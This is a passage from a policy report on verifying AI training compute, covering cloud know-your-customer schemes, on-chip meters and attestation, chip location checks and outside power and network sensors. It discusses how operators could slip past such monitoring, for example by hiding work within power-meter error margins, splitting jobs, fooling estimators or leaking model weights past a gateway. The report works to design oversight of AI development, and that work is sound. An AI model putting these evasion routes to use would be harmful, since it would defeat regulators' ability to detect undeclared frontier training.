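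The provider would start each customer's calculation from the bill. An H100 running at its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a customer would need at least 2.8 million chip-hours to reach it, costing about $5.6 million. Real utilisation is lower, so most customers would need more. To avoid missing anyone, the provider could check every customer above 2.8 million chip-hours, without estimating utilisation. It would have to adjust that number for other chips and for training at lower numerical precision, which makes chips faster.

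This would spare nearly every ordinary customer. It would also fail if someone rented two million chip-hours from each of two providers, since neither would see a customer above the threshold. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate to prevent this, but that means sharing the names and totals of customers below the threshold, either with competitors or with the government. Road agencies avoid this problem because one odometer adds up all the miles a car drives, whoever sends the bill.

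According to Egan and Heim, using the totals that providers already hold "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective". This is mostly right for the provider, which would learn little it did not already know from billing, but less convincing for the government, which would receive names and totals it does not have now. Oregon's privacy rules likewise exist largely to control who else sees the data that account managers already hold.

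### What a cloud company can tell from its own records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They argue that compute providers could help enforce AI rules by protecting models from theft, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying what customers report and cutting off those that break the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding.

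Their main technical claim is that a provider can probably learn how much compute a customer's workload used, and what type of work it was, without reading any code or data. The provider can calculate the amount of compute from chip-hours. It can probably tell a large training run from inference using the basic technical data it holds on how customers use its hardware, because the two tend to use hardware differently. This information would help show whether a large customer had trained a frontier model, which cannot be determined from an invoice alone.

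Cloud providers already measure chip-hours to charge for them, so the claim that they can measure how much compute a customer uses is stronger than the claim that they can identify the type of workload. Heim and colleagues say only that providers could likely develop methods to tell workload types apart, and they list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer that knows what the provider is looking for may be able to disguise a training run.

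A provider currently needs direct access to a customer's code and data to find out what data the customer used for training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The provider would have needed the same access to answer the 2024 rule's question about malicious uses. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to use special hardware to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

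A provider's records would be most useful for checking developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues point out that regulators depend heavily on what AI companies tell them, and that the companies have growing reasons to hide things. Suppose a developer tells a state that it trained its latest model with fewer than 10^26 operations and used only rented chips, and each of its providers discloses only how many H100 hours it billed the developer for. If the total is 20 million hours, even perfect utilisation would give only 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which supports the claim. If the total is 200 million, the regulator would have a good reason to ask what else the developer used them for.

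### How a cloud company differs from an account manager

Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, a cloud company would have much the same role as an account manager in Oregon. It would give the government even less information, because it would report only on very large customers, while an account manager reports a total for every car.

The comparison with Oregon's account managers is weaker when a cloud provider has its own interest in AI, because account managers neither compete with drivers nor invest in them. Google rents chips to AI developers and also trains its own Gemini models. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. All three sell compute to the companies they back. A provider might be slow to report a customer it has invested in. It might also use its verification duties to learn about a rival's plans, for example by asking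 what a large reservation of chips is for.

When a company trains models on its own chips, there is no intermediary. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal. But the company would still be reporting on itself, as developers do under the European and state laws. This exception is large, because five technology companies own most of the world's AI compute. An outside auditor, of the kind Illinois requires, might be a better substitute for the account manager, with the right to compare a company's own chip records with its reported training compute.

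KYC schemes and Oregon's mileage program also have opposite rules on keeping data. Oregon's account managers must destroy location and daily mileage records within 30 days of finishing with them. KYC schemes require providers to keep records, because investigators may need them after something goes wrong. A compute rule could set a long retention period for names and monthly totals and a short one for login records and minute-by-minute hardware data.

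### What each rule collects

The table sorts the fields in each rule and proposal. Activity records here include descriptions of a model, its training and any incidents, because these concern what a developer did rather than how much compute it used.

| Rule | Usage total | Identity | Activity record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Estimated training FLOP | Developer and model | Method of estimation |
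| EU request for exemption | Number of training examples | None beyond the notification | Test results, model design, data selection, training techniques |
| EU documentation, on request | Computing resources and energy used | Developer and model | Model design, training process, data |
| California | None | Developer's website and contact route | Model descriptions, safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports |
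| New York | None | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | As in California |
| Illinois | None | As in New York | As in California, plus the redacted audit report |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | None, but the peak speed of large clusters | Developers, cluster owners and locations | Training activities, security measures, safety test results |
| 2024 cloud rule, customer file | None | Name, address, payment source, email, telephone | IP addresses, if logged over time |
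| 2024 cloud rule, training report | Estimated operations | Foreign customer | Dates of the run, possible malicious uses |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Chip-hours, converted to operations | Verified identity of large customers | Whatever a "high-risk" profile requires |

A regulator that wanted to collect as little as possible would sensibly start with a report containing the developer's name and one FLOP figure, but no American state asks for that combination.

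### Objections and replies

Cloud companies can object to the cost of checking documents, training staff and answering questions from officials. Small providers would find this work harder than large ones. Critics also worry that new duties would strengthen the few companies that dominate the market. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their scheme targets only providers that can support large-scale AI and workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A check that costs a few thousand dollars would add little to a contract of that size. This argument does not apply to the 2024 rule, which required identity checks on foreign customers however little compute they rented.

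The idea has had some industry support. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft proposed KYC for AI compute. A company of Microsoft's size can handle the paperwork more easily than its smaller competitors can, so its support is little evidence of how they would cope.

For civil liberties, the number of people affected matters more than the cost. A rule limited to foreigners still affects Americans, because a provider has to ask all its customers who they are to find the foreign ones. Someone renting a small server for a political dissidents' website may have good reasons not to give a name. A high compute threshold would address most of this concern, since hardly any private individual spends millions of dollars on chips, but it would have to apply to the identity check as well as the report. The 2024 rule did not apply a threshold to the identity check.

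Thresholds can also fall over time. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess theirs regularly as training becomes more efficient. If officials keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models trained with less compute, the scheme will gradually reach universities and small companies. A legislature could keep this from going unnoticed by requiring a public vote before any reduction. The "high-risk" profiles need similar safeguards, because a profile based on a customer's nationality or field of research would single people out for reasons unrelated to how much compute they use. These safeguards would not settle whether the US Constitution allows the government to demand such records without a warrant.

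Foreign customers have a different complaint, which is that the reports would go to a government they did not elect. A European hospital group or a ministry in Asia may not want American officials to know how much AI training it does, and a company may suspect that the information will reach its American competitors. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. They suggest common international standards and verification methods that reveal less, but acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how to persuade other countries to join.

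Other countries' participation also affects whether the scheme would work. If only American providers had to report, both customers with something to hide and honest customers who valued confidentiality could rent chips abroad. The US government would then know less about them than it could have learned from an American provider's ordinary bills.

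## Meters and signed records inside AI chips

When a company trains models on its own chips, a regulator who doubts its reported FLOP figure has no cloud provider's billing records to check. Several researchers have proposed putting a meter inside the chip. Like an odometer, it would keep counting wherever the chip was and whoever owned it. But the parts that could report how much a chip has worked could also report its location or stop it from working without permission. Public debate about AI chips has mostly focused on location and remote shutdown.

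### How a chip could report its own use

A monthly report from a chip might work like this:

1. A counter in the chip adds up the operations it performs. The owner must not be able to reset it or switch it off.
2. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The reply has to include this number, so the owner cannot send last month's report again.
3. The chip produces a short report with its serial number, the random number, its total and a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.
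4. The chip signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer burned into the silicon. The signed report is an attestation.
5. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key and confirms that the firmware is an approved version.

An H100 that ran throughout June at 40% utilisation would report about 10^21 FLOP.

The signature proves that the report came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it on the way. The count could still be wrong if the firmware miscounts or the chip is damaged. The verifier also needs a list of all the company's chips, because the company could otherwise leave some out.

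Privacy depends on what the firmware is allowed to send. The same counter could supply one figure a month or one every second, so the firmware or the law has to set the limit.

### Shavit's training logs

Most of these designs go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to check how much compute a company used, how it trained a model, and on what data. A counter cannot show the last two, so his chips would keep a log of the model itself.

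During training, a model's parameters, or weights, are spread across the memory of many chips and change after every batch of data. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze a chip and copy its share of the weights to the developer's own storage. It would also calculate a short fingerprint of the copy, called a hash, and keep the hash on the chip or send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

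The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data and versions of the weights saved during training. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to hand over the transcript of the training that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would repeat only short stretches, starting from one saved version and checking that the training led to the next.

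Shavit thinks it is plausible that nobody could invent a false training transcript that ended in the same weights, but he treats this as an open problem. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same numbers, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. Developers would also refuse to hand over their data and weights. Ansari explains that Shavit therefore proposes running the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

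The hashes serve the same purpose as the commitments in a cryptographic toll meter, and the inspections serve the same purpose as roadside photographs. But inspectors must also check for tampering, because they read a log made by the chip itself, whereas a roadside camera observes a car independently of its meter.

An inspector needs to find only one chip with evidence of a forbidden run. Suppose a developer with 1.7 million chips secretly uses 30,000 of them for a run that has already passed a legal limit. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days. A chip picked at random then has a chance of 30,000 / 1,700,000 × 0.95, or about 1.7%, of holding evidence. Inspecting 137 chips would give a 90% chance of catching the developer, by the same formula as for spot checks on toll roads.

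Snapshots from before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could legally have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator could make up for this by inspecting as if the limit were half as high.

He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. Finding any run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number to about 23, but the number grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

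A harder problem is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to identify which jobs it should log, so some chips would have to be exempt. The log could then rule out forbidden training only on the monitored chips.

### A second processor to check the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, record them and sign statements about them. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

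The design would be open source so that rival governments could check it. Oregon's volunteers could not tell what a sealed mileage meter transmitted, and a Chinese ministry would have the same problem with a sealed American processor. Publishing the design helps only if the factory follows it, so Petrie and colleagues suggest taking apart some of the finished parts and comparing them with the plans.

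The guarantee processor would measure compute by attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model. Their processors would add the amounts on the receipts to get 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator could be told only that the model took less than 10^25. That would reveal less than the European notification does. The processors would have to track where each result went, or they might count the same work twice.

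Receipts for declared models cannot show that the company has no undeclared model. Petrie and colleagues would check for one with compute accounting, which compares the sum of all the jobs at a site with the site's capacity. Over a 30-day month, 30,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the receipts cover 8 million hours of declared training, 5 million of answering requests and 1.6 million when chips were idle or switched off. That leaves 7 million hours unexplained, enough for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

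Petrie and colleagues describe this sum in FLOP, but it would also have to cover chip time. A chip at 40% utilisation leaves 60% of its theoretical capacity unused, and a FLOP total alone would not be enough to tell that unused capacity from a hidden job.

The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run past a set limit. David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept and is one of the paper's four authors, imagined chips that checked every rule themselves and sent nothing to any authority. The paper concludes that this is probably not feasible, at least at first. A chip cannot determine whether someone is searching for a security flaw to repair it or to exploit it. Early versions would also need physical inspections, which require a register of each chip's owner and location. The version that replaced Dalrymple's original idea therefore still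 has to send out some information.

### What current chips have and lack

Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development, although several of the parts already exist. The H100 has counters for FLOP, memory use and power draw. It also has a secret key from the factory, accepts only signed firmware at start-up, and can produce attestations.

AI chips lack a usage count that their owners cannot falsify. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. Engineers built these counters to find faults in programs, and even the H100 has no sealed log.

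| Part | In current chips | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Yes | Protection from the owner |
| Sealed usage log | No | A working design |
| Signing key | Yes | Protection from skilled physical attack |
| Attestation | Of firmware and settings | Of usage, across a whole training cluster |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | No | A working prototype |

Attestation has improved faster than Ansari's account suggests. Ansari repeats a statement from 2025 that secure modes on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. Intel's documentation now lists attestation for groups of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. However, a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and a signed statement about their firmware does not show how many operations they performed.

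According to Ansari, the cheapest meter would reuse the existing counters. It would suit a cloud company that did not want to cheat, but an international agreement would need something closer to a guarantee processor. A third design would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across each chip and give each block its own allowance of computation. At 40,000 transistors a block, they would take up only 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would have enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

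Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a full system. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in early 2027, meters would become widespread sometime between about 2032 and 2035.

Ansari argues that the meter need not be unbreakable, as long as tampering costs more than compliance or leaves marks that an inspector can find. A government with a specialist laboratory could probably defeat a single chip, but defeating thousands by hand would be impractical. A secret weakness added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

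Monfared and colleagues tested a method that needs no trusted parts in the chip. A verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, based on new random numbers, and times the answer. A chip busy with another job takes longer. Another puzzle tests whether data is in the GPU's fast memory.

These puzzles use power and chip time, and Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators, not proofs. The puzzles cannot show how many operations a chip performed last week. They might be more useful for testing a company's claim that certain chips are idle, since an idle chip should solve them at full speed.

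### Counting, locating and disabling

A counter poses little risk to privacy if it reports rarely and usage is totaled across many chips before anything leaves the site. Shavit's log is more sensitive. A hash reveals nothing by itself, but checking it requires the data, settings and weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. If the chips belong to a cloud company, those secrets may be its customers'. A sensible rule would use totals for routine reports and transcripts only when the totals are inconsistent.

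Locating a chip requires only its signing key and a clock. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away, since the signal has to go there and back. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but she cannot make it seem closer unless she copies its key to another machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

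Such a check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also cannot show who is using the chip, so it would miss a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia over the internet.

Imprecision helps protect privacy, and Petrie and colleagues propose increasing it. A chip could delay its reply so that the measurement was just precise enough to confirm the right region. Or it could contact the landmark anonymously, work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area, much as Oregon's first meters kept totals for zones instead of recording routes.

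Location is also less personal for a data-centre chip than for a car, because a chip may stay in the same rack for years. An army or intelligence agency might still want to hide where its data centres are. The risk to individuals would grow if the rule spread to chips in home computers. Shavit's scheme leaves those chips out because he considers policing personal machines unethical.

The power to disable a chip mainly threatens its owner's independence. The usual proposal is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. An authority would stop a chip by not renewing its licence rather than by sending a stop signal, which the owner could block. In one scheme that Ansari describes, the chip would then fall to 1% of its normal performance. A government with this power could shut down a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute. It could also threaten the owner's privacy by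 demanding more data as a condition of renewal.

Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to sign each licence, or always allowing a basic set of harmless uses. Neither is necessary for a meter that only counts usage. Road agencies can bill drivers, and fine them if necessary, without being able to stop their cars.

Keeping these functions apart is difficult because they use the same key and firmware. If a chip needed a response from a landmark before it would run, whoever runs the landmark could disable the chip by withholding the response. A firmware update could also add location checks or licences to a meter that owners had accepted only for counting. Petrie and colleagues think a permanent limit on what updates can do is probably not feasible in early versions.

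Open-source code would let owners see such a change, but they could not refuse it if the chip stopped working without the update. Petrie and colleagues think the best protection would probably be a chip that only verifies claims and never forces an update. But some owners would then keep firmware with known security flaws.

### The dispute over location checks

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft listed three ways to track chips: facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves.

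That summer, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for China. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, China's internet regulator accused the company of building in kill switches for disabling the chips remotely.

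Nvidia answered both governments in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such functions and argued that they never should, because hackers could use them too. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust in the systems that used it. Nvidia contrasted such devices with software that customers choose to install.

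The Clipper Chip is a good argument against secret access and off switches, but a weaker one against a published meter that can only sign a total or a location. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's firmware is closed source, so a suspicious government cannot check the company's denial by reading the code. Open designs such as the guarantee processor are meant to solve this problem.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that customers would install themselves. Anyone could read the code for the part that runs on customers' machines, and the service could not change how a chip worked. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes Nvidia as saying that neither it nor anyone else can disable its GPUs remotely.

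The industry still opposed a legal requirement. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

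On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), which is a small number compared with OpenAI's capacity alone. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

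Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia offers signed integrity checks only for its two newest chip families, so H100s in the service do not get them. The service collects much more data than a location check needs. Converge Digest lists processor, network, power and temperature readings, which together could show when a customer was running a large job. Nvidia says customers control these readings, but it has not said whether the US export agency will receive any of this data outside audits.

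Within a year, software that Nvidia had introduced as optional became compulsory for some of its customers, who may not mind much. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. European hauliers similarly accepted distance meters in exchange for concessions.

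On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December. The act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by checking either their location or the owner's inventory. In Faisal's account, the act would not require chips to count their operations or have an off switch.

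## Measuring compute from outside the chip

The operator being measured controls any meter inside its chips. A verifier could instead install its own sensors around the chips, such as a power meter on the supply cable or a network tap, which copies data passing along a cable. The operator cannot change these readings by altering the chip's firmware. But the sensors measure electricity or traffic, so the verifier has to infer how much computing took place.

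### Why a verifier might want its own sensors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust the security features built into AI chips. Manufacturers compete on speed, and better security can make a chip slower. If the United States and China were checking each other, one of them would probably distrust the factory that made the chips. Similar security technologies also have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's in 2024. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the silicon is permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

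A separate sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip. The verifier can have it made by a supplier it trusts and add it to chips already in use. The main difficulty is that precise readings might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of them. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

The operator also has to trust the sensor, which could contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a published design, take apart a random sample of devices and keep the rest off the internet.

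### From electricity to operations

Estimating compute from electricity use is like estimating mileage from fuel purchases, except that a chip's energy per operation varies far more than a car's fuel economy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power use like this:

P = rF + P₀

Here P is power in watts, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power consumed by everything else, such as cooling and current leaking through idle circuits. The verifier can measure only P.

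Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 60 are overhead. The other 240 watts can power 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second if each operation takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 2.4 × 10^14 if each takes 1 picojoule. The power trace is the same in both cases. Measuring for longer would average out the meter's errors but would not reveal the energy per operation.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies on Nvidia's A100, the chip generation before the H100. Multiplying 8-bit zeros took about 0.8 picojoules per operation, while the most demanding 32-bit numbers took 19.5, about 25 times as much. Even within the 16-bit format common in AI training, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others. The researchers could not vary the voltage on their machine, but they estimate that it changes the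 energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

### How much a power meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues define beta (β) as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot rule out, divided by the most the machine could have done in its declared number format. If β is 0.1, the verifier cannot exclude hidden work equal to 10% of the machine's capacity in that format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work.

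Energy and time both limit hidden work. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, so it must allow for the most energy the declared job might have needed. If the job needed less, the difference could have paid for other operations. Those operations also had to fit into capacity that the declared job did not use. β is the smaller of the two limits:

β = min [ (h(r_high − r_low) + u) / r_hidden , (1 − h)γ ]

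- h is the declared work as a share of capacity.
- r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take.
- r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation might take.
- u is the uncertainty about overhead, spread over the machine's full capacity.
- γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one.

In this example, an A100's declared work is 16-bit and uses 40% of its capacity, and its hidden work is 8-bit. Then r_high is 2.19 picojoules, r_low is 1.10, r_hidden is 0.51, u is about 0.13 and γ is 2. The energy limit is (0.4 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.11, and the time limit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. β is the smaller of the two limits, about 1.11.

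The worst result at any level of declared work is 1.16, which means that a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out that the machine had performed more hidden operations than it could have performed openly. Even this result assumes the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran and which format it used.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it sets the energy per operation and the overhead to their worst values for the verifier, and a real chip may be unable to reach them all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested pairs of runs that used the same energy, where only one run in each pair contained undeclared operations. The largest undeclared load that passed the energy check was 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. But the hidden operations in that test took only 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy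 needed to multiply zeros. Operations from a real language model took about five times as much, so the test does not show that anyone could hide useful training on that scale.

### What extra information is worth

A verifier can reduce β if it has information beyond the power reading. The table applies the A100 results to the earlier example of 30,000 H100s, whose full capacity over 96 days is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each of the last three rows also assumes the conditions of the rows above it.

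| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations it could not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Power and number format, calculated worst case | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Power and number format, demonstrated in a test | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as part of a real language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
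| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the measurements come from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a bound for a whole data centre. The measurements also count 8-bit whole-number operations, which are not strictly FLOP. Taken at face value, the demonstrated margin is large enough to hide a run at the old American threshold of 10^26. Even under the strictest assumptions, a run above the European threshold of 10^25 could stay hidden.

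No verifier could achieve the results at the bottom of the table today. Rerunning the declared work shows how much energy it uses only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because voltage changes with clock speed. Without it, β stays at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed statement, the data centre could hold it constant, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use.

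The biggest improvement in the table after that, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about what the operator wants. The researchers measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small public language model, and found that it needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They do not claim that all useful work needs that much energy. A more cautious verifier could assume only that hidden training would use a 16-bit format, as most training does. That assumption lowers the 1.16 figure to 0.66 and the 0.34 figure to 0.23.

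A real meter would probably do worse than these figures. Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a counter on the chip, which they trusted as they would a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply cable would also measure the energy used for power conversion and cooling, which would make the overhead harder to estimate.

Because β is a share of capacity, the amount of compute a meter could miss grows with the size of the fleet. With a β of 0.059, a meter on 1.7 million H100s, roughly OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, could miss 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

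### Estimating an ordinary training run

Power measurements give a much better estimate of compute when the verifier already knows what kind of job is running. In *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory ran 21 small training jobs on a hobbyist's single-board computer. An estimator based on power and memory activity estimated the jobs' compute with an average error of 4.5%.

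In 2026 the same researcher moved to two V100s, which are older data-centre chips, and tested 88 configurations of a language model training job. The estimator now used three signals: power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips. The researcher fitted it to two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

Adding the other two signals to power raised the estimate's median error from 12.9% to 15.1%. A small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%. If power alone also works on larger systems, a verifier could estimate a training run's compute without tapping the connections between chips.

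The researcher then tried to fool the estimator. The most successful tactic raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator under-reported the compute by 41%. With that error, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would appear as about 9.4 × 10^25, just under the old American threshold. To catch every run above the threshold despite such errors, a regulator would have to investigate every estimate above 5.9 × 10^25, including those for developers who had stayed within the limit. The neural network version was the most accurate on ordinary jobs but also the easiest to fool.

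In another test, the monitoring software counted one job as four smaller ones. A regulator should therefore add up all the work at a site instead of comparing each apparent job with the threshold.

These tests were easier than a real dispute would be. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, and ruled out tampering with the signals and any tactic that more than doubled the chip time. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, so the method has not yet been shown to work with a meter that a verifier controls.

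The estimator's 10% error is consistent with a β of around 1. All 88 configurations trained language models in a 16-bit format and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, so the energy per operation varied relatively little, whereas Kimpson and colleagues allow the operator to run any workload. Power readings could therefore be a useful check on the FLOP figure a European developer reports, since 10% is well within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts. However, they would be weak evidence that a rival government was hiding nothing.

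### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

A network tap can show much more about a job than a power meter. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the links between chips, which carry the parameters and instructions of a training run. These links handle terabytes per second and are often built into the chip's package, so engineers would have to redesign the hardware to tap them. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they carry less of the job's data.

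Either kind of tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample of the traffic. If the operator encrypts the traffic, the verifier's analysis also requires the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the boundary of the data centre instead. All traffic would pass through a gateway that calculates a hash for each batch of data entering or leaving, the same kind of short fingerprint that Shavit's training logs use. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data.

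Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random. The operator would send the corresponding prompts and answers to a secure facility, which would run the model again and check that it produced the same answers. The verifier would learn whether they matched without seeing the text.

The roadside photograph formula gives the number of checks needed. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

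Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not altered them. The gateway also overwrites technical fields in each message that could carry a secret signal. It fills them with random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose the result.

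A hash can still reveal a short text. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing many messages together. PrETP's random numbers prevent the same kind of guessing.

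The gateway is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. It cannot directly detect the work, and an operator might benefit from work whose results stayed inside or left in a very short message. The verifier would also need guards or cameras to make sure there was no other connection.

The largest remaining gap is that small random variations in a model's answers could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would close much of the gap. The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

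### What the sensors reveal and who holds the data

How much a sensor reveals depends on how often it reports and where it sits.

| Sensor | What it reveals beyond a total | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, one reading a month | Almost nothing | Verifier |
| Power meter, one reading a second | When large jobs start, stop and pause | Operator, with inspectors reading it on site |
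| Antenna beside the chips | Clock speed and possibly the model's design | Operator, with inspectors reading it on site |
| Tap between servers | Samples of parameters, data and instructions | A secure computing cluster that both sides supervise |
| Gateway at the boundary | Number and timing of batches, and the text of those checked | Verifier for the hashes, operator for the text |

A detailed trace of a data centre's power use is also a record of its activity. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes tens of thousands of chips changing their power use at once when a job starts, ends or pauses to save its progress, which can change the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. A competitor with that trace could tell when a training run began and how often it stopped.

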